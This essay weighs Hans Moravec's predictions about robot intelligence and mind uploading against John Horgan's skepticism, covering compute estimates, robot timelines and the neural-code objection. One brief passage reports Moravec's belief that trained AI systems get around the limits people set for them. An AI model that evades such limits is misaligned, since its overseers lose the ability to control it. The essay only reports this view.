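# John Horgan's Skepticism of Hans Moravec's Predictions about Robot Intelligence and Mind Uploading

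## What Moravec predicted and how he calculated it

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who helped found the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980. In two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence within about forty years and that people would be able to move their minds into computers. John Horgan, an American science journalist best known for *The End of Science* (1996), interviewed Moravec in the 1990s and rejected both predictions. In books and in columns for *IEEE Spectrum*, *Scientific American* and his own website, Horgan has argued that forecasts of thinking machines keep failing, that nobody knows how brains encode minds, and that the hope of living on in a computer is religious.

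Moravec uses "human-equivalent machine" to mean a computer or robot that can do what a typical person can do, including seeing and moving. Mind uploading, which he also calls downloading, means moving or copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. He predicted dates for human-equivalent machines but not for uploading. He calculated those dates by estimating how much computing a brain does and then when that much computing would be cheap.

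### From the retina to the brain

Moravec came to the first question through robot vision, having spent the 1970s trying to get a robot across a room. Charles Platt reports in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile, that by 1979 the robot reached its goal three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet. Moravec's adviser at Stanford, the artificial intelligence pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for full intelligence and lacked only the right programs. Working with cameras convinced Moravec otherwise. As Moravec (1998) recalls in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, the laboratory's computer needed seconds just to access every point of one image and hours to match the views from two eyes, while human vision does far more every tenth of a second.

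To put a number on the shortfall, he needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job computers could already do. He chose the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina does more than register light: its layers of cells pick out edges and movement, and about a million nerve fibers carry the results to the brain, each reporting roughly ten times a second. Computer vision programs extract the same kind of features, and Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, puts the cost at a minimum of 100 computer instructions per result. That gives:

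1,000,000 fibers × 10 results per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

This is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, the unit Moravec usually uses), about what a Cray 2 supercomputer could do at the time.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the less certain step in the calculation. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but takes up 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. Moravec chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise. This gave an estimate of 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain, about a million times the power of a typical desktop computer of the late 1980s.

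Ten years later he raised the figure. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of *Robot*, keeps the retina at 1,000 MIPS but multiplies by the full volume ratio of 100,000, for a total of 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. In *Rise of the Robots*, his *Scientific American* article of December 1999, Moravec uses weight instead, counting only the 0.02 gram of the retina that processes images. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, which gives 75 million MIPS, and he rounds that up to 100 million. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, slightly simplifies this history. He says that he based the 1988 figure on neuron count and the later one on volume, but the 1989 article uses a compromise between the two.

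Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS estimates the computing power needed for a machine that performs like a person. Simulating a particular person's brain neuron by neuron would take more. The figure allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec grants is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, since a neuron can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate assumes efficient programs that do the job of a thousand-neuron assembly without copying its parts.

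Moravec's estimate is also of the computing power needed to run such a machine after it has been trained. He expected the training to happen on factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the one inside the robot, and the results to be copied to the robots. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026) asks whether he would still base his estimate on the retina today, or on training, data and the efficiency of algorithms.

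Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and takes the near-tie as support for the estimate. This support is weak because nothing independent of the match establishes that fraction. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, is franker about the limits of the evidence, calling the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges."

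### From computing power to a date

For the second step, Moravec plotted how much calculation a dollar had bought since 1900, including the human operator's wages in the cost of the early mechanical machines. This trend is longer and looser than Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip at regular intervals, though people often use that name for falling computer prices in general. On Moravec's chart, the cost of computing fell a thousandfold every twenty years, so power per dollar doubled about every two years. A desk computer that is a million times too weak needs two successive thousandfold improvements, which gives Moravec's famous figure of forty years. Supercomputers, only 10,000 times too weak, would be powerful enough in "a little over twenty years," though the charted rate gives about twenty-seven.

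Because Moravec's calculation assumes that computing power doubles steadily, a tenfold error in his brain estimate changes the predicted date by less than seven years. If he had scaled by neuron count alone, he would have predicted his desk computer for around 2021, and if he had scaled by volume alone, for around 2035. The date depends far more on whether prices keep falling at the same rate.

In the 1998 revision, Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold. He also lowered the price at which a robot's controller would be commercially viable from $10,000 to $1,000, reasoning that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when, as he put it, inexpensive originals were available in the millions. Both changes made the target harder to meet, but he also calculated that computing power was growing faster. By his reckoning, its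 doubling time had shrunk from two years to eighteen months in the 1980s and to twelve months in the late 1990s, so the necessary hardware would reach home computers before 2030.

Small differences in that doubling time change the forecast considerably. In 1999 Moravec judged that a typical personal computer was still about a million times too weak. Closing that gap would require about twenty doublings, which would take 20 years if power doubled every year and 40 if it doubled every two years. Moravec wrote that it would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace," a more cautious estimate than the one-year doubling he reported in the same passage would imply.

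| Forecast made | What Moravec expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Human equivalence in a personal computer (10 trillion instructions per second) | Within forty years, about 2028 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion instructions per second in a $1,000 computer | The 2020s |
| 1999 | Mobile robots with lizard-like abilities, able to do simple chores | 2010 |
| 1999 | A freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities | 2040 |

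Moravec updated the 1999 article in 2008 as *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American. The update kept the 2010 and 2040 dates but raised the computing power of the lizard-like robot from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS.

### Enough hardware, or an intelligent machine?

Two of the dates in the table are for computers and two are for robots, and they are easy to confuse. Readers still disagree about what *Mind Children* predicted. Some think it predicted human-level AI around 2010, when a supercomputer would first be powerful enough. Others think the predicted date was 2028, and others think the book gave dates only for the hardware.

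Moravec's texts leave unclear whether he was predicting only sufficient hardware or an intelligent machine. *After Life* puts the hardware less than fifty years away and gives software a separate schedule: general-purpose robots by 2000, robots that can rehearse actions in an internal simulation of the world by about 2020, and reasoning programs ready to add to them by 2030. The combination "may take many years to consummate fully," which puts the intelligent robot some time after 2030. Yet in the preface to *Robot*, Moravec summarized the earlier book as having scheduled "humanlike performance" for personal computers in forty years, which sounds like a prediction of the intelligent machine itself.

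Moravec could blur the two because he thought software follows hardware fairly closely. His evidence was the history of AI. By his account, computers in general grew a hundred thousand times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly the level of an insect. Budgets had shrunk as fast as prices, and laboratories went from multimillion-dollar computers to $10,000 workstations. Around 1990, when budgets could shrink no further, power per program began doubling every year, and soon machines were reading text, recognizing speech and driving across the country. He concluded that AI's disappointing first decades were a poor guide to the decades to come. His argument explains well why progress had been slow, but it doesn't show that the programs will follow once there is enough computing power. Moravec knew he was assuming that they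 would. He acknowledged that he would be proved wrong if robots with the power of a whole brain still lacked some human or animal skill, and that scientists would then have to look for what brains have that computers lack.

Moravec had repeatedly moved his predicted date back, which did not help his case. In the mid-1970s, he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo program might reach human equivalence in ten years. By the end of that decade, he estimated twenty years, on a supercomputer. In both 1988 and 1998, he estimated forty years.

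In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (November 28, 1998), the interviewer asked whether robot intelligence would be like fusion power, which always seems to be thirty years away. Moravec first joked, "Patience," and said that fusion now looked only ten years away. He then answered seriously that small-scale controlled fusion might be impossible, since nobody has seen it in nature, whereas every human being proves that a few kilograms of matter can be intelligent. He added that the estimated date for sufficient computing power had moved closer, from 2030 in *Mind Children* to about 2025 in *Robot*.

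That second point is fair, but it concerns the hardware, and the question was about intelligent robots. Moravec said that, "left to me", the robots would probably take another forty years, while "vigorous young developers" might need less than thirty. He had allowed a leisurely ten years for each stage of development and called himself conservative in his old age. The charge therefore holds for the robots, at least if one takes Moravec to have promised them by 2028 in his 1988 book.

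### Building a mind from the bottom up

The stages were central to Moravec's plan for the software. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes four generations of "universal robot," one per decade from 2000 to 2040. The first has the brainpower of a reptile and can see, move and handle objects, but only as its programs direct. The second learns from success and failure, like a simple mammal. The third continuously simulates its surroundings, so it can try out an action in simulation before performing it. The fourth adds reasoning, which Moravec expected to take largely ready-made from conventional AI research.

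Moravec started with lizards because, he argued, the things people find easy are the hard ones for machines. By the early 1970s, programs could prove theorems about as well as college freshmen, while robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution: seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over perhaps a hundred thousand. He also pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly flooded by advancing computer performance. Arithmetic, in the lowlands, flooded first, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks that would flood last. In 1998 he predicted that the water would reach the peaks in about half a century.

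Horgan often groups Moravec with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than people, or merged with them, change life in ways no one can foresee. Kurzweil, however, preferred to reach machine intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain, which means studying how it works and building simulations from what one learns. When the two men shared a panel, Moravec said that simulating neurons takes more computing than his own method, which replaces a few hundred neurons at a time with the most efficient code that does the same job. Kurzweil's approach also can't get far without a good understanding of the brain. Moravec took hints from biology where he could, but in principle his robots could reach human level while much of the brain remained a mystery. The objection that nobody understands brains therefore weakens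 his forecast for machines less than it weakens Kurzweil's.

Neither robots in stages nor a copied brain quite describes the systems that arrived. In 1989 Moravec thought artificial neural networks were at their best in simple learning of the kind slugs do. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), an account on a Chinese news site of a new interview with him at 77, he says that AI is broadly on his schedule, but that he had expected modules coded by people for each function and not networks that grow their abilities out of data. (He is a little hard on himself. By 1998 he was writing that robot programs already learned most of their content from examples.)

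### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec worried that if his work succeeded and machines outgrew people, he would spend a long life listening to them explain their discoveries in baby talk. He saw uploading as a way to join them instead.

The procedure in *After Life* starts with a patient lying awake in an operating room beside an empty computer. The patient's skull has been numbed and opened. A robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimeters and record the pulses passing among the neurons there. From these measurements, "added to a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture," the surgeon writes a program that models that layer of tissue. The surgeon then feeds the program the same inputs the tissue is getting and adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

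Then the patient gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes override the real tissue and send the program's signals to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases it a few times and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the tissue that no longer has any effect, and moves down to the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes in a new one.

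Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes an earlier version that transfers clumps of about 100 neurons at a time. He insisted that he meant it as more than a thought experiment and considered such transfers real possibilities "for the foreseeable future." The procedure depends heavily on the comprehensive understanding it assumes, and Horgan challenges that assumption directly in his second objection. The button is also a weaker test than it looks, because if the program sends out the same signals as the tissue did, the patient will report that nothing has changed whether or not anything has.

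Moravec argues that the person who wakes up after the surgery would be the same person. He holds a view he calls pattern identity, in which a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." He contrasts this with body identity, in which a person is the particular stuff of a particular body, so a copy is an impostor and the surgeon is a killer. He compares a person to a sentence, which remains one message no matter how many books it appears in.

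Moravec argues that if a machine scans you, takes you apart and builds two copies elsewhere, both are you. If someone destroys one copy immediately, he says, nobody has died, because the other can still think and do everything the destroyed one might have. But if the two live separately for a year, they become different people, and killing either is murder. Between these cases, how much is lost is a matter of degree. Similarly, a recent backup tape would save most of you after a fatal accident, but not what had happened since the recording.

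The slow surgery is therefore optional. If pattern identity is right, a single quick scan preserves the patient just as well, and Moravec offers one as an alternative "for the squeamish." But if body identity is right, removing a brain in thin layers kills its owner as surely as removing it all at once. The gradual method makes the idea easier to accept, because there is no obvious moment at which the patient stops existing, but it doesn't show which view is right.

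Moravec predicted that people who survived mind uploading would think a thousand times faster, have spare copies in case of accident, and travel between planets by laser beam. They might have to leave Earth early because, as he remarked in 1999, the people still living there might not tolerate them.

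## Horgan's doubts about machines matching human intelligence

Horgan interviewed Moravec for the last chapter of *The End of Science*, a book about whether scientists have great discoveries left to make. The book goes field by field, and Backreaction's *Book review* (2018) lists "machine science" last, meaning research that intelligent machines might continue after people had reached their limits. Moravec told Horgan that such machines would want basic knowledge for its own sake, and he expected them to keep competing with one another.

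Horgan enjoyed this kind of speculation without believing it. Early in the book he describes his favorite, in which machines turn the whole cosmos into one information-processing network, and calls it "not science, of course, but wishful thinking." That judgment applies to the most distant future Moravec predicted and leaves open whether a machine could match a person by 2028 or 2040.

Horgan had already had a similar conversation with Marvin Minsky, founder of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, republishes his account of a day there in May 1993, when AI was doing so badly that colleagues warned him not to raise the subject too bluntly. Minsky said that people might be nearing their cognitive limits but would soon build machines that surpassed them as scientists. Horgan answered that this would be machine science,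 not human science. "You're a racist, in other words," Minsky said, and Horgan saw no sign that he was joking.

For Horgan, the point of science is for people to understand "what we are, where we came from and where we are going," and a theory that only machines could follow would not help them do that. Minsky thought people were "dressed up chimpanzees" who ought to build something smarter. When Horgan asked what machine scientists would study, Minsky suggested, without much enthusiasm, that they might try to understand themselves. But Horgan's view of what science is for is no objection to Moravec's forecast. Machines can have their own science only if somebody manages to build them, and Horgan needed another argument to doubt that anyone would.

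### The argument from failed predictions

In the chapter "Artificial Common Sense" of *The Undiscovered Mind* (1999), Horgan argued that the leaders of AI had misjudged their field so badly that there was little reason to trust the next set of predicted dates. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Both were wrong. By the late 1990s a computer could beat the world chess champion, but no machine had common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

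In 1984, as an editor at *IEEE Spectrum*, Horgan worked on an article in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. Horgan tracked him down while researching *The Undiscovered Mind*, and Hayes-Roth admitted that AI had not lived up to expectations. He explained that a program that plays chess is very hard to adapt to anything else.

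Few people in the field would have disputed Horgan's facts. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, Minsky concedes that none of the "expert systems" of the 1970s had general intelligence or common sense. According to *American Heritage*, most of the industrial applications that followed in the 1980s failed, and in 1989 the Pentagon gave up on a "smart truck" meant to drive itself around a battlefield. Even Moravec wrote in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) that computers were "still much stupider than people in most areas," and added, "Not for lack of trying." In *After Life* he complained that AI programs had no real knowledge of their subjects, and in 1999 he wrote that robotics had "failed rather completely" to live up to its early predictions.

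Moravec and Horgan disagreed about the reason, which Moravec thought was that the computers had been far too weak. McCarthy had hoped to match human intelligence on a 1960s mainframe that ran a million instructions per second, a ten-millionth of Moravec's 1988 estimate for a brain. In the 2026 interview that Huxiu retells, Moravec says this disagreement with McCarthy was his main reason for writing his books.

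This is a good answer to the argument from failed predictions. Forty years of failure are about what one would expect whether minds are too complicated to build or the computers were a million times too weak. Because the failures are about equally likely under both explanations, they hardly favor either one. Simon and Minsky's failed predictions also don't count for much against Moravec, who thought their hardware was hopeless.

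(Minsky had his own explanation. He told Horgan that AI researchers suffered from "physics envy" and kept trying to reduce the mind to a few simple formulas, when a real mind has many different methods and switches between them when one fails.)

Moravec acknowledged, though, that weak computers are an excuse for the failures only until computers become powerful. He had also made a ten-year forecast himself in the mid-1970s, and it failed too.

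Horgan had a second argument that applies to Moravec, although he aimed it at scientific progress in general. In *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, Horgan (1997) objects to people who assume that science will keep advancing rapidly because it has done so for a century. He calls this a deeply flawed inductive argument, since the modern era of progress may be "an aberration, a fluke." Moravec's chart of computing prices is open to the same objection, because a hundred years of data did not guarantee that the trend would continue for the next forty.

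Horgan's case against AI is also inductive, since he expects new forecasts to fail because the old ones did. Repeated failure is a reason for doubt, but it's a poor guide to when the failures will end. In the second half of the same essay, *A Talk by John Horgan*, he supports his view that applied science is also approaching its limits with the examples of fusion power, the effort to halt aging, and cancer. Fusion research had taken fifty years and billions of dollars, and American cancer mortality had stayed roughly flat since President Nixon declared war on the disease in 1971. The fusion example still holds, because nobody sells fusion power yet. But the American cancer death rate had already peaked in 1991, and it has since fallen by about a third.

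### Horgan's columns from 2020 to 2026

Horgan returned to the subject in December 2020, in a *Scientific American* column, "Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?" He retold the Hayes-Roth story and granted that AI was booming again, with speech and face recognition built into phones and cars, but he did not think the boom had brought general intelligence any closer. The timing was unlucky, because about six months earlier OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which could already attempt many tasks that nobody had specifically programmed it to do.

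Since ChatGPT appeared, Horgan has continued to complain about hype in a column titled "Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype." He has also taken up other questions in "Can a Chatbot Be Aware That It's Not Aware?" and "Free Will and ChatGPT-Me." These are good questions, but he was not asking them in 1999. Simon, Minsky and Moravec predicted what machines would be able to do. Whether a machine is aware of anything is a separate question, and it would remain open even if the machine passed every one of Moravec's tests.

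Horgan has not retracted the larger thesis of *The End of Science*. In May 2026, the host of Flux's *Science was always threatened by human limits* asked him whether he would, thirty years on. "Well, no," Horgan said. "I think I was onto something." When he reposted the Minsky profile in January 2026, he called the current excitement about AI a "brouhaha," though he also hinted that the state of the field in 1993 would now surprise people.

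### Computing power and intellectual work

Moravec's hardware forecasts did very well. In 1988 he expected a personal computer to reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2028. Sony's PlayStation 5, a $499 game console released in 2020, performs about that many. Gwern calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate." Moravec had also predicted 100 trillion in a $1,000 machine for the 2020s. A graphics card that Nvidia released in 2022 does about 83 trillion for $1,599, or roughly $900 in 1998 money, not including the rest of the computer. These chips reach such speeds only when they do many similar calculations at once, so the comparison with Moravec's instructions per second is loose.

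No game console is as intelligent as its owner. The most capable AI systems run in data centers, and their developers use far more computing to train them than Moravec allowed for running a mind. On the least generous reading of *Mind Children*, Moravec got the date wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) wrote an imaginary speech in which he promises "strong AI" for "2010 or thereabouts," and no such AI existed then. If he meant 2028 or later, his prediction is much easier to defend.

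In mathematics, machines are now doing work that the best human specialists had failed to do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP that month. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. In programming, machines still rely on people. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

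This counts against Horgan's conclusion that dates such as Moravec's deserved little trust. For intellectual work, the date has turned out to be roughly right, or at least far closer than a reader of *The Undiscovered Mind* would have guessed. Horgan's premise about common sense has also held up poorly. A chatbot can talk sensibly about almost any everyday matter, which the expert systems couldn't do. It still makes mistakes that no person would make, but few people would now say that machines wholly lack common sense.

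Horgan's distinction between machine science and human science has become more interesting now that some machine science exists. So far, people have been able to follow the machines' work. In October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that overturned two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. Horgan could fairly reply that one such case doesn't show that people will always be able to keep up, and that a proof in computer science is far from a discovery on the scale of natural selection or quantum mechanics, the kind he said would not come again.

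### What Moravec got wrong about the method

Moravec stopped publishing and giving talks a few years after *Robot* appeared. He was tired of traveling to persuade people and preferred to build things, so he started Seegrid, which makes industrial robots. For years he turned down interviewers, but in April 2026 he let a journalist visit him at home in Pennsylvania, apparently for *New York* magazine. According to Huxiu, he now has myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles, and spends most of his day in a recliner with an iPad, talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power and starship design.

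Moravec thinks that AI is broadly on track and that the rest won't take long. He was astonished that neural networks brought it this far. Geoffrey Hinton was developing them in the 1980s on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec, like most of his colleagues, did not take them seriously. They seemed to him to imitate a structure that nobody understood. He compares this to a cargo cult, in which people build control towers and airplanes out of bamboo and wait for real cargo to arrive. He had not expected such a method to produce, almost overnight, a program that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

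The doubt was reasonable, and it is close to Horgan's own view that people can't reproduce a mind they don't understand. Hinton didn't know enough about the brain to model it properly, but the networks worked anyway once there was enough computing power and training data. So Moravec was right that computing power was lacking, but wrong about what it would run. The method that worked doesn't fit Minsky's diagnosis very well either, since it relies on one general way of learning at enormous scale rather than on a collection of special methods that people had designed.

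A forecast surely deserves some credit even if it came true by a route that the forecaster had dismissed. Moravec's central claim was that intelligence would arrive when computing became cheap enough, whatever the programs looked like, and very few people believed it. According to Huxiu, Gwern once thought the idea smacked of numerology but later accepted it completely. Moravec modestly says that sometimes one just gets lucky. He may be right, because a single success of this kind doesn't prove that the retina was a sound basis for the calculation.

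The surprise also upset an important part of Moravec's plan. He had imagined that people would program every nuance of the robots' motives, as parents might with their children if they could. Engineers can't do this with a neural network, because its abilities come from training rather than from instructions people write. Moravec has noticed that such systems get around the limits people set for them, and he doubts that the limits will hold. Even if they do, he expects that people will have to make way for the machines.

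### Robots

The forecasts for robots have been much less accurate. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected that by around 2001 a thousandfold increase in computing power would make possible machines that could see and move about as well as a reptile. By 1999 he had moved his forecast for a lizard-like household robot to 2010, but in 2010 people still could not buy a general-purpose robot to do simple chores.

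Moravec's predictions about simpler robots were more accurate. In *Robots Rising*, an interview that J. R. Molloy reposted to a mailing list in 2001, Moravec said that by 2008 the first specialized utility robots "should be crawling around many homes." The Roomba robot vacuum went on sale in 2002, and by 2008 iRobot had sold millions of robots. But Moravec and his wife have owned a series of robot vacuums, and he says their current Roborock is the first that does what he was hoping for in the 1980s.

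The missed date of 2010 is the best evidence against Moravec, because weak computers can't explain it. His 2008 update said that a lizard-like robot would need 20,000 MIPS. Ordinary desktop processors had passed that mark before 2010, but the robot didn't appear, so something other than computing power was missing. Horgan's distrust was justified on this point, and so was his complaint that the dates keep moving.

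Robots have improved since, though it's hard to say by how much. The New York Times describes humanoid robots from Figure and other companies folding laundry, putting away toys and sorting parts in a BMW factory, and notes that the results seem impressive "at least on video." Their makers hope to train them the way chatbots are trained, on large amounts of data, including decades of footage of people doing things. But a video of someone folding a shirt doesn't record what the fingers feel, and there is no collection of touch data on the scale of the internet. In late 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

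Robots that need to see and steer but not handle objects have come further. Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

Gwern notes that language models write and reason well but remain physically incompetent, which strongly supports Moravec's paradox. But Moravec also thought that full human intelligence would be reached through robots, with reasoning added last to a machine that could already get around in the physical world. Language models skipped his lizard, mouse and monkey stages and learned a good deal about the physical world from human writing.

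### The dates still to come

It is too early to tell whether a robot will have a human intellect by 2040, as Moravec predicted. The line under the headline of his 1999 article, *Rise of the Robots*, gives the date as 2050. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) about a related milestone, when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters, assuming the milestone is reached this century.

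Both dates are later than Moravec's, even though the task doesn't require a body. But the institute's standard is stricter than his, since a machine could match a typical person long before it outdid nearly all the lawyers and all the accountants. The panel also answered before that autumn's mathematical results.

Human dexterity may take robots the longest to match. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, is among the most persistent skeptics about humanoid robots. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to stand near unless someone invents a new kind of mechanical system for them. If he is right about dexterity, at most four years will remain after robots' hands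 improve before the date Moravec predicted for human-level robots.

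## Horgan's argument that minds cannot be copied without the neural code

Horgan's objection to mind uploading was that nobody understands brains well enough to copy one. Moravec gave no date for uploading, so Horgan could not object that the date had passed. He made his argument most fully in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), an article for a special issue of *IEEE Spectrum* on the Singularity. *Scientific American* published his revised version, *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, in 2016. In 2008 Horgan named Moravec among the enthusiasts, along with Kurzweil and the author and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In 2016 he named only Kurzweil, but the argument had hardly changed and still applies to Moravec.

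Horgan argues that engineers could not move a mind into a computer without knowing the neural code, his term for the rules by which brain activity becomes perceptions, memories and intentions. Neuroscientists don't know these rules, and Horgan quotes the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel as saying that "no one has the foggiest notion" how brains make minds. Neuroscientists have several candidates for the code, but each has serious flaws. There may not even be a single code, because the rules may differ between species, between hearing and smell, and even between people. Horgan therefore sees no prospect of uploading, however fast computers become.

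In *The Myth of Mind Control*, an earlier version of the argument published in Discover, Horgan doubted that neuroscientists would be as lucky as the biologists who cracked the genetic code. Optimists could cite that code as a precedent because some biologists had feared it was too complex to crack, and it turned out to be astonishingly simple.

### What the code might be

Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes, of about a tenth of a volt that last a thousandth of a second. Because one spike looks much like another, the information must lie in how many spikes a neuron sends, when it sends them, or which other neurons are firing too.

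In the 1930s the British neurobiologist Edgar Adrian isolated sensory neurons from frogs and eels and found that a stronger stimulus made them fire faster, up to about 200 times a second. This is called a rate code, and researchers have since found it in many animals. Horgan thinks it is too crude to be the only code neurons use, and compares it to communicating only by humming at different pitches.

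In a temporal code, the timing of the spikes matters as well. Horgan gives the example of the sequences 010101 and 100011, where 1 is a moment when a neuron fires and 0 is a moment when it doesn't. Both contain three spikes, so they mean the same thing in a rate code but can mean different things in a temporal code. Over six moments, a rate code can distinguish seven messages (zero to six spikes), while a temporal code could distinguish 64.

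Horgan reports that some neuroscientists expect temporal codes to predominate in areas involved in higher functions such as decision-making, where neurons fire only once or twice a second on average. The blogger Derek James, reviewing the article in Thinking as Hobby's *IEEE on The Singularity*, called this a bit misleading because spike timing also serves simpler functions that scientists understand well. Barn owls, for example, use it to locate sounds: neurons serving the ear nearer the sound fire slightly earlier than those serving the other ear, and the owl's auditory system works out the direction from the difference in timing.

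Population codes spread information over many neurons. The Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman proposed that when someone sees an animal, groups of neurons representing different memories (dog, cat, weasel) compete until the brain settles on the closest match. Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch suggested in 1990 that neurons firing in step, about 40 times a second, play a key role in consciousness. But Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried, working with epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains, found single neurons that responded to pictures of a particular person, such as Bill Clinton. This finding revived an idea neuroscientists had long ridiculed as the "grandmother cell."

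Koch told Horgan that there may be no universal principle, because brains invent new codes as they need them. This did not surprise him, because the sounds in words change within a fraction of a second while smells come and go much more slowly, so the same code would hardly suit both. James replied that brains must still work by regular principles, even if no single one covers everything. This seems right. Having many codes to crack makes the job longer, but scientists can work on them one at a time, as they did with the owl.

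A few years later, Horgan asked Koch whether anyone would ever crack the neural code. In Scientific American's *Christof Koch on Free Will, the Singularity and the Quest to Crack Consciousness*, Koch replied "Of course" and said that in some ways neuroscientists could do it already. From the blood flow in the visual part of a person's brain, they could infer with reasonable success which of many YouTube videos the person was watching. That falls far short of reading a memory, and Koch was skeptical of the Singularity. He compared the belief that scientists would understand even a mouse's brain within a decade to the belief that the rapture is imminent.

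### How much computing is a brain worth?

Horgan also describes how enthusiasts estimate the brain's computing power. They treat each spike arriving at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as one computer operation:

1 quadrillion synapses × 10 spikes per second = 10 quadrillion operations per second

This is 1,000 times Moravec's 1988 estimate from the retina and 100 times his 1998 one. (The count of synapses is itself uncertain. Koch and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, writing in the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, put it at a couple of hundred trillion, which would cut the total to about a fifth.)

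If computing power keeps doubling, a hundredfold gap delays the forecast by only about 7 doublings and a thousandfold gap by about 10. At one doubling every two years, the thousandfold gap would move the hardware date Moravec predicted in 1988 from about 2028 to about 2048.

Supercomputers have already passed Horgan's figure. In 2008 IBM offered a machine that could in theory reach 3 quadrillion operations per second, though no customer had ordered one that large. In 2016 Horgan wrote that some supercomputers had exceeded 10 quadrillion. He did not think this brought uploading any closer, because nobody knew what program to run on them.

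Horgan also doubted that the estimate of the brain's computing power based on counting spikes was high enough. Steven Rose, a neurobiologist at Britain's Open University, suspected that brains also process information through genes, hormones and other mechanisms at scales larger and smaller than the neuron. If so, the brain's computing power might be many orders of magnitude greater than the estimate.

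In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain at different levels of detail. Most of the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap expected that a successful copy would require simulating the brain at one of the three levels from spiking neurons to chemistry.

| What the computer keeps track of | Operations per second | Doublings beyond Moravec's 1998 estimate |
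|---|---|---|
| Retina-style processing, scaled up (Moravec, 1998) | 10¹⁴ | 0 |
| Spikes arriving at synapses (Horgan's figure) | 10¹⁶ | 7 |
| Spiking neurons and changing synapses (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ | 13 |
| Electrical state of each small part of each neuron (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²² | 27 |
| The same, plus the chemistry inside those parts (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁵ | 37 |
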